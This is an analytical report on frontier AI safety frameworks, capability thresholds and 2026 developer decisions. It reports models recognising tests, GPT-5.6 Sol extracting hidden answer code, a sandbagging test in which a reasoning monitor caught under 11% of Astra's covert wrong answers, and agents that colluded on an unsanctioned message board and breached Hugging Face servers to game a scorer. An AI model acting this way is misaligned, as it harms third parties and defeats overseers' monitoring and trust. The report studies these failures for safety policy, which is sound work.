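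Low success rates matter because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 10 runs of a test, but someone who uses it for 10 real attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a bigger problem for cyberattacks than for laboratory work, where each failure uses up time and materials.

Repeating one task is also a poor substitute for testing many. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who saw ten failures on one of these tasks would learn almost nothing about the others.

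For biological threats, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to base the decision on several kinds of evidence, because a single test is unlikely to give a clear answer. It concedes that nobody yet knows which combination would be enough.

### When benchmarks and the laboratory disagree

A randomised trial allows a rare comparison between test scores and real uplift. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without their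 usual misuse filters. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%). The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that models reduce the chance of success.

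Leading models were by then outscoring experts on some benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Models that gave these novices only modest help would therefore have triggered an alert set at expert level on those benchmarks. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

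The trial does not show that the models were safe. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pooled estimate makes a tripling unlikely but is compatible with a doubling. A developer whose threshold was twice the normal success rate would therefore not know whether these models had crossed it.

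Other features of the trial could have made it overstate or understate the risk. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials that a terrorist would have to find, and the researchers had split the work into separate tasks. But people with more practice might get more out of the same models, and newer models may be better. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and on the assumptions used for the buffer, model ability would have grown by a factor of 2.8 in that time.

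Studies done entirely on a computer don't need a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes one in which 57 novices worked on written questions, programming and longer computer-based tasks in subjects such as virology. Researchers can repeat such a study more easily than a laboratory study when a new model appears, but it can't measure whether people could carry out the work by hand.

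### Models that outgrow the tests

A test stops giving warning once models can do nearly everything in it. METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of how well models work alone, had this problem in 2026. The time horizon is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert needs. To estimate it, METR runs the model on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates success to task length.

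METR can place that curve only if it has tasks that the model cannot do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would have lowered the estimate by 40%.

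METR enlarged its task set by a third in January 2026, to 228 tasks, but only five of them were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. A little over three months later, in May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the enlarged set.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Tasks like this should take longer to saturate, but people have to grade them, which makes frequent testing harder.

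When a benchmark can no longer distinguish one model from the next, developers need other evidence. Some system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, rely on staff surveys. Employees have used the model for real work, which no benchmark fully captures, but they know which answer could delay a launch. Google DeepMind may look at how much AI has accelerated its own research. This measures the danger more directly, but a company that waits for its research to accelerate loses some of the warning.

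METR spent 11 weeks trying to measure that acceleration at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. It examined internal test scores and information about how the company trains its models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is twice the expected pace, so METR's best estimate is at the threshold and its range extends well above and below it.

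Anthropic had said in August that its models had not reached this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks they now appear to have crossed it, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had given some warning six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote, with an estimate of at least 1.5 times. Outsiders who looked only at released models would have had less warning, because the acceleration is much clearer when the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's evidence, so readers cannot fully check the estimate.

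### Models that recognise the tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reported that models sometimes recognised that they were being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues add that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, and warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release as a result.

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The effect on the result was enormous:

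- counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours;
- leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not Critical for self-improvement under OpenAI's framework, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend. That was probably reasonable at the time, but a long-term trend is weak evidence against a sudden departure from it.

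Sol's cheating could raise its score, but deliberate underperformance would be worse for early warning because it could make a dangerous model look harmless. In its report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum did not yet consider unprompted underperformance a significant risk. Some developers nevertheless cross-check answers and study the model's reasoning for signs of it, and the Forum suggests that an unexpectedly low score may justify more testing.

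Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who sees a model only shortly before release can't tell whether it behaves better or just hides its misbehavior better. METR thinks that telling the difference would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

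### Acting when tests cannot rule out danger

When tests are weak, a developer can treat a threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out, as Anthropic did when it activated ASL-3. Under this rule, a poor test leads to more caution, so a developer that wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards has a reason to pay for a better test. If the rule instead required proof of danger, the developer could save money by testing badly.

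The drawback is more false alarms, and whether they are worth accepting depends on what response the alarm requires. Suppose a certain ability, in a model without extra safeguards, would cause $20 billion of expected harm, and either of two responses would prevent all of it. Filters that cost $100 million are worth installing if there is more than a 0.5% chance that the model has the ability. A pause in development that costs $10 billion is worth it only if the chance is above 50%. Being unable to rule out the ability is therefore a good reason to install filters, but usually a much weaker reason to stop development.

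False alarms also cause harms that such a calculation can easily leave out. Filters block biologists and security researchers with legitimate questions, and staff may take the next alarm less seriously. Once the tests saturate, a developer that can't rule out the ability in one model probably can't rule it out in any later model either. Every new model then counts as over the threshold, so the trigger no longer distinguishes between them. The safeguards may still be worth keeping as standard practice, but the developer needs a higher threshold and a new test to get warning of more dangerous abilities.

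*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, argues that false alarms are already common for automated research. It uses data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. METR itself has found that AI performs substantially worse when its work is scored as a whole rather than by automatic checks.

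Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat a long time horizon as proof that AI can do a researcher's job. It is less useful for judging Anthropic, which he says has not released comparable data. The two findings may also be compatible, because AI could be poor at long, messy projects and still speed up research considerably by taking over the parts where success is easy to check.

### What would settle the dispute

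A record of past warnings would help more than further argument about individual tests. To build one, developers would publish in advance the scores that trigger an alert, then run uplift trials on the same models whether or not they triggered one. If alerts usually came at least one testing interval before trials found substantial uplift, the case for fixed thresholds would be much stronger. A model that scored well below the alert level but greatly helped novices in the laboratory would be serious evidence against them. Years of alerts with little uplift in trials would support the view that fixed thresholds are too crude.

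Even a good record would not persuade some supporters of a halt, because they expect new abilities to appear suddenly. They would give more weight to evidence that developers can predict the next model's abilities. A developer could record its forecasts before each large training run and let an outside evaluator compare them with the finished model. Repeated large forecasting errors would suggest that no practical buffer is wide enough.

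The uplift trials would have to be much larger than the one by Hong and colleagues. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, researchers need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They would also have to finish the trial before its results no longer applied to current models. Researchers could use fewer participants if they chose tasks that more people complete, or if they measured intermediate steps, where Hong and colleagues found differences that did not appear in the final success rates.

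## What developers did when thresholds were reached

A developer can ignore a test that gives good warning, so supporters and critics of tripwires also disagree about whether a threshold changes what a company does when obeying it would be expensive or cause delays. Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had to decide how to treat models at or near one of their own thresholds. The table lists the main cases.

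| Date | Model | Threshold | Evidence | Finding | Response | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's threshold for helping people with basic training obtain weapons | Tests that did not settle the question | Not determined | ASL-3 filters and security | None |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High, biology | No definitive evidence | Treated as High | Safeguards for High at launch | None |
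| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind's cyber alert | Early-warning evaluations | Alert reached, critical level not | Mitigations for cyber misuse | None |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High, cyber | No definitive evidence | "Cannot rule out" High | Monitoring, rerouting of risky requests, vetted access | None |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind's cyber alert | Better results than Gemini 3 Pro | Alert reached, critical level not | Mitigations continued | None |
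| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | Useful technical help, but weak scientific judgement | CB-1 uncertain, CB-2 not reached | Stronger filters; separately, access for selected partners only | No general release |
| August to September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical, cyber | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | "Cannot rule out" Critical, then Critical | Some work paused, stricter controls, restricted cyber functions | Several weeks for parts of the work |

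OpenAI's Critical level for Astra is the only capability threshold in the table that a developer definitely found its model had reached. Google DeepMind's two findings concern the lower alert threshold, and in most of the other cases the company acted because it could not rule out that its model had crossed the threshold.

### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic started work on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was its newest model. That model did not require them, but the company expected that later models might, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold.

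Anthropic presented its use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a voluntary precaution, which its policy allowed. But the same announcement says the policy required stronger safeguards for any model that Anthropic had not yet found to be far enough below the threshold. Anthropic had made no such finding for Opus 4, so on this reading ASL-3 was compulsory, and the case is evidence that a written rule worked. If Anthropic had a free choice, the case instead shows that its leaders were cautious in 2025.

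Anthropic installed language models as filters that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material about weapons. To protect the model weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access. It also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, this gives staff time to notice a theft. For example, copying one terabyte at 10 megabytes a second takes about 28 hours.

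Anthropic then had to decide whether the filters were good enough. Its policy required them to be robust against "persistent attempts to misuse" the model, but did not specify how robust. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as requiring the company to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. The company acknowledged that someone could read the standard more strictly, for instance as covering unlikely routes too, but rejected such readings because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits.

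Anthropic's best evidence came from a public challenge to get past an earlier set of filters. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. This is a serious obstacle for an amateur. However, the filters Anthropic put into its products were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat. The company also admitted that it had less protection against people who needed only a little help.

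Anthropic's interpretation of the standard was reasonable, since no safeguard stops every attack. But the company wrote the standard, chose among several interpretations of it and then judged that it had complied.

Anthropic had also reserved the right to remove the safeguards if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It never removed them, and under its current policy it plans to keep or improve them. These safeguards are probably the clearest lasting change that any threshold has produced.

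### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI did something similar two months later. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate software for its user, as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. OpenAI had announced in June that its models were approaching High and described the safeguards it was preparing.

After that, the rating became routine. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, it reported that it was treating the model as High in biology "like other recent models" and using the safeguards it already had for the GPT-5 family. A company has to build new safeguards when a model first crosses a threshold, but it can reuse them for later models with little extra work.

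GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below High, but warned in that model's system card that it expected its models to reach High "in the near future".

The two public accounts of the February finding differed slightly. According to the system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High and was acting because it could not rule this out. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). The card's account fits better with *Model Evaluation*, by the testing company Irregular, in which the model did well on narrow, clearly defined tasks but completed none of the long attack scenarios. Irregular described High as a conservative way to handle the release, which OpenAI can adopt based on early signs.

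OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and reserved some advanced capabilities for vetted users. It also redirected suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber skills, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. The company expected this to affect a very small share of traffic, so the precaution was probably a small burden. Critics nonetheless accused OpenAI of breaking California's new law with this release.

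### Google DeepMind's repeated alerts

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are a milder kind of tripwire, because reaching one calls for analysis and a response plan but does not by itself block a release. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in November 2025. Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that month, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and manipulation, and included an exploratory look at misalignment.

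The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had stronger cyber skills. Google's model card, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, reports that the model, like its predecessor, reached the alert threshold but did not help attackers enough to reach the critical level. Google continued its existing mitigations.

This is how an alert is meant to work, but it becomes less useful once a model has triggered it. If a more capable model also triggers it, the result doesn't show how much of the safety buffer is left. To find out, Google DeepMind would need a harder test or a second alert closer to the critical level.

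It is also hard to tell what the alerts changed. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level, as a normal part of development, so some of the cyber mitigations might have been in place without an alert.

### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic imposed the most expensive restriction in the table although no threshold had triggered it. On 7 April 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. It offered the model only to a limited group of organisations for defensive work. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that its developer did not initially release to the public at all.

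Anthropic restricted access to Mythos after staff saw what the model could do and concluded that attackers would benefit from wide access. In a footnote to the model's system card, Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy had no cyber threshold.

The policy did require Anthropic to assess the model against its other thresholds:

- **CB-1, known weapons.** Anthropic found it hard to be confident either way. The model could give specific, usable information that might save even experts a lot of time, so the company applied improved filters and judged the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".
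- **CB-2, new weapons.** Anthropic believed the model fell short because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at deciding which hypotheses were worth pursuing.
- **Sabotage by a misaligned model.** This threshold applied to Mythos, as it had to some earlier models. Anthropic put the risk at very low, but higher than before.
- **Automated research.** Progress had been faster than the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than help from AI. It held the conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.

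None of these findings would have prevented a general release of Mythos. Anthropic thought the risk from new weapons would stay low even after such a release, though with substantial uncertainty.

The policy also allows Anthropic to spend less effort on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. For example, when Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, a finding that it had reached CB-1 would have required no new measures, because the company's plan at that level was to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections.

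Anthropic used Mythos internally while keeping it from the public. Staff had access from 24 February, the day version 3 of the policy took effect, after a 24-hour review of the model's alignment. The company had never before held such a review ahead of wide internal use. By April, Anthropic reported that employees relied on the model heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks. The restriction on public access therefore did much more to address misuse by criminals than the risk of a misaligned model inside the company.

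On 7 April, Anthropic published the risk analysis that version 3 of its policy requires at a public deployment, but some partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that this probably breached even the lighter duties in version 3, since Anthropic seems to count its later release to about 40 more organisations as public deployment.

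It is less clear whether Anthropic also missed its 30-day deadline for internal models. It published 42 days after wide internal use began, but the 30 days start only when the company determines that a model poses significant added risks. The policy set no deadline for that determination. The author doubts that the lapse matters much for catastrophic risk, but worries about a company that can't reliably follow its own checklist. The loose wording seems the more important problem, because a deadline does little to constrain a company that can choose when the 30 days start.

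### OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical

GPT-6 Astra is the closest case to a real test of a tripwire, because OpenAI's Critical level can require the company to stop developing a model. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

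OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, while work that met them continued. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights. Automated monitors began to check the model's reasoning in all its agentic uses, including training, and could alert staff so they could interrupt dangerous activity.

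Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that this assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. In February, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. If it had applied the same rule to Astra, the model would have counted as Critical from August 7, and the framework would have required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

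OpenAI could fairly reply that the new security requirements were those safeguards, so the framework allowed work that met them. But the company was writing the requirements while deciding which work could continue.

It is hard to say how much of the delay the threshold caused. OpenAI had also stopped certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter standards for them, and restarted the largest on 28 August. OpenAI links the two-week pause to the incident, not to the Critical level. The best-documented interruptions might therefore have happened even if Astra had been much less capable.

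### The evidence that Astra was Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had used both automated benchmarks and tests run by experts.

One benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the model had partly remembered the answers. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one that was already public, and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this version than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two previously unknown flaws.

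The expert tests matched the wording of the threshold more closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and some common research tools. They then supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. Astra produced a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, but the specialists found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

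Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also completed nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI could have used these results to avoid the Critical label. One of the two ways to reach the threshold is to break into "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI could have argued about "many" or "hardened". It did not, which counts against the prediction that companies will always interpret vague wording in their own favour. However, the label was less of a burden by September than it would have been in early August, because OpenAI had most of the safeguards ready.

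### The thresholds Astra did not cross

OpenAI also rated Astra as High in biology and below High in self-improvement. The framework leaves out the scores behind these decisions, but the system card gives several of them, so readers can check some of the reasoning afterwards.

OpenAI compared Astra with experts on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting to assess whether the model had reached the High threshold in biology. Astra passed three. It scored 63% on one of these, below the pass mark of 80%, but OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. This rule is cautious, since a model that refuses may know the answer. OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are now too easy to be informative, and says that laboratory trials might eventually change its conclusion.

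The four current tests for OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology measure skills related to designing new biological agents, and Astra fell short on all of them. OpenAI consulted outside experts on the pass marks, which it calls preliminary. It introduced three of the four tests with this model. One of the tests it retired had a file setting whose name gave away part of the answer, and some earlier versions of the model had detected this.

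In the main self-improvement test described in the card, Astra fixed 78% of 41 bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve. OpenAI says this was below its High threshold. The maximum score is 100%, so the next model needs to gain at most 22 points to reach that threshold.

These findings depend on the model doing its best, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model underperformed covertly. When researchers told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Nothing in the biology results suggests that Astra held back on its own, but OpenAI can learn less from a low score as models get better at hiding their ability.

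### Release in stages

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the Critical finding and 27 days after the first announcement. An internal advisory group had made a recommendation, and the company's leaders had decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cyber functions restricted. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary form of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack. With access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI first gave advanced cyber access to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through the programme. Ordinary users could still have the model review their code for weaknesses, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

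Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI admitted these limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to protect themselves. The company warned that its monitors might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. It now runs those monitors on nearly all the work Astra does with tools for customers, which takes significant computing power.

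The safeguards have gaps. Astra refused 91.5% of deliberately difficult attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters have to stop the rest, about one attempt in 12. Four outside firms tried to break the whole system and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure, but OpenAI's own searches found some that it then had to fix. The monitor for misaligned behaviour runs alongside the model instead of approving each step, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

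OpenAI also released Astra knowing that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The company promises not to accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned. This limit amounts to another tripwire, but OpenAI has not yet published it.

On 29 September, less than four weeks after the launch, the company added "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, to the system card.

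### What the framework required and what OpenAI chose

The framework required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards during development and before release. These safeguards had to protect against attackers using the model and against the model acting without permission. Under the framework's procedure, the advisory group was to make a recommendation and the company's leaders were to decide.

OpenAI had much more freedom over the details. It chose how strict the new controls would be, which work to pause and who would get the restricted functions. It also went beyond what the framework clearly required by telling the public about Astra while its assessment was still provisional, and by saying it would ask government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model.

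The halt was the part of the framework that could have hurt OpenAI most, and the company handled the case in a way that largely avoided it. In August, it said only that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, it announced in a single statement that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI therefore never publicly acknowledged that Astra was Critical and its protections inadequate at the same time.

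That may be good planning, since a company that sees a threshold coming should have the safeguards ready when the model gets there. But a company that wanted to avoid a halt could act the same way by delaying the formal finding until it was ready to release. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart without a deadline for moving from "cannot rule out" to a decision.

### Did thresholds change what companies did?

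The main argument for thresholds is that they prompt companies to prepare. Anthropic began work on ASL-3 while its newest model was still below the threshold, and OpenAI announced that its models were approaching its High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. The companies then introduced safeguards that used computing power, blocked some harmless requests and made the products more annoying to use. Anthropic might have built its filters without a threshold, but Karnofsky's account of the work inside the company suggests that they would have been weaker or come later.

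The record also includes Astra's delay of several weeks, a noticeable wait when developers are competing so closely. OpenAI never published the original release date, so nobody outside the company can calculate the exact length of the delay.

On the sceptical reading, every model in the table was released to customers, and in each case the developer itself judged the release safe. Mythos Preview went to far fewer customers than the others, but Anthropic's policy did not require that restriction. Models of the same class followed, and by the time of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic was adjusting the instructions it gives its models on claude.ai, its public service.

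An if-then commitment lets a company release a model once it has the promised safeguards, so a release alone is not a failure. Seven cases are also too few to show that the reviews are a formality. A strict reviewer who would block one model in five at this stage would still approve all seven about 21% of the time (0.8<sup>7</sup>), if the cases were independent. The record may also leave out some successes, since a company that retrained or abandoned a model after a bad test result would have little reason to announce it.

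A case in which the safeguards were not ready and the company waited at obvious expense would be stronger evidence. Anthropic came close to such a case in early 2026, when it was struggling to rule out that its models could automate entry-level research, but it replaced its policy rather than waiting. That autumn, METR's best estimate put the company right at the new threshold for automated research. Anthropic postponed its next training run but did not attribute the delay to the threshold.

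Thresholds seem to have worked best when a company could comply and still sell its model. Developers responded to them by building filters, tightening security and holding back particular functions. No developer is publicly known to have cancelled a model because it crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI did shelve the planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, later in September, but it did so because of how the model behaved in tests.

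## Do capability thresholds miss dangerous behaviour?

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, but most capability thresholds are based on what a model can do. A less skilled model may repeatedly try to act without permission even if a more skilled one never does. In the most serious incidents of 2026, agents (models that use tools to work through long tasks) took actions that nobody had requested while companies were training and testing them. These incidents are the best evidence that safety frameworks focus on the wrong thing.

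### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had solved 198 of the tasks before the incident. An internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol caused most of the trouble. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate, and never intended to release it.

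In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work alone shared an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and copied private data. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but carried on. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

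The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the automatic scorer would reject an answer obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their results.

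Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand transcripts, but they relied heavily on AI tools to read the material, and OpenAI could redact their report. They did not check OpenAI's account of its response.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies. Infosecurity Magazine reported in a headline that Anthropic's Claude had escaped a test and breached three companies.

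### Which tripwire should have gone off?

As written, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework probably did not require the monitoring that could have stopped the attack. OpenAI had not rated any of the models involved Critical, so the framework did not require the safeguards that apply during development at that level. At the High level, safeguards against a model's own actions need to be in place only before the model is widely used inside the company, and only a small number of staff used the research model.

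Perhaps OpenAI should have rated the model Critical, a level that covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that agents working together can successfully attack hardened production systems, which sounds very close to that description. But OpenAI was running ExploitGym partly to find out how capable its models were, and a capability threshold offers little protection against an accident during the test that measures the capability.

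The agents also achieved more together than any could have alone. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A test that scores each agent separately would therefore have underestimated what 700 of them could do.

OpenAI's framework for regulators comes closer to covering the incident, because its definition of loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls. But its tiers for that risk mostly describe what a model can do. It is also unclear whether state incident laws would have helped.

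An alarm based on behaviour did go off. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI shut down the compromised system and revoked the agents' credentials, but it resumed cyber tests two days later. The leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

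Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after another alert.

On 27 June, OpenAI staff had an alert and correctly identified its source, but apparently no rule required them to stop the run. Better capability thresholds would not have provided such a rule.

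### The same ability, different behaviour

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Adding ChatGPT's system prompt and the software that normally surrounds the model could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The model's skill was presumably much the same in both settings, so a capability rating would not have reflected most of this difference.

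Behaviour can also change during training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their assigned task and communicated with each other without authorisation. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. A chart of how often these two behaviours occurred could have served as an early warning, but OpenAI identified the trends only after the attack.

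Models from the same family may behave differently too. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on an unreleased relative of Astra gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. The two models had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. A developer therefore can't safely predict a model's behaviour from that of another model with similar abilities.

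Some problems appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes a rule it adopted in August. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

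Under this rule, an uncertain investigation leads to a pause. In June, responders had already linked the alert to real agent activity, so the new rule would have given them a strong reason to stop the run. This assumes the system had given the alert its highest priority, which depends on what OpenAI counts as a critical boundary. The August announcement does not list these boundaries. It also presents the pause as an expectation, although SecurityWeek reported it as a requirement.

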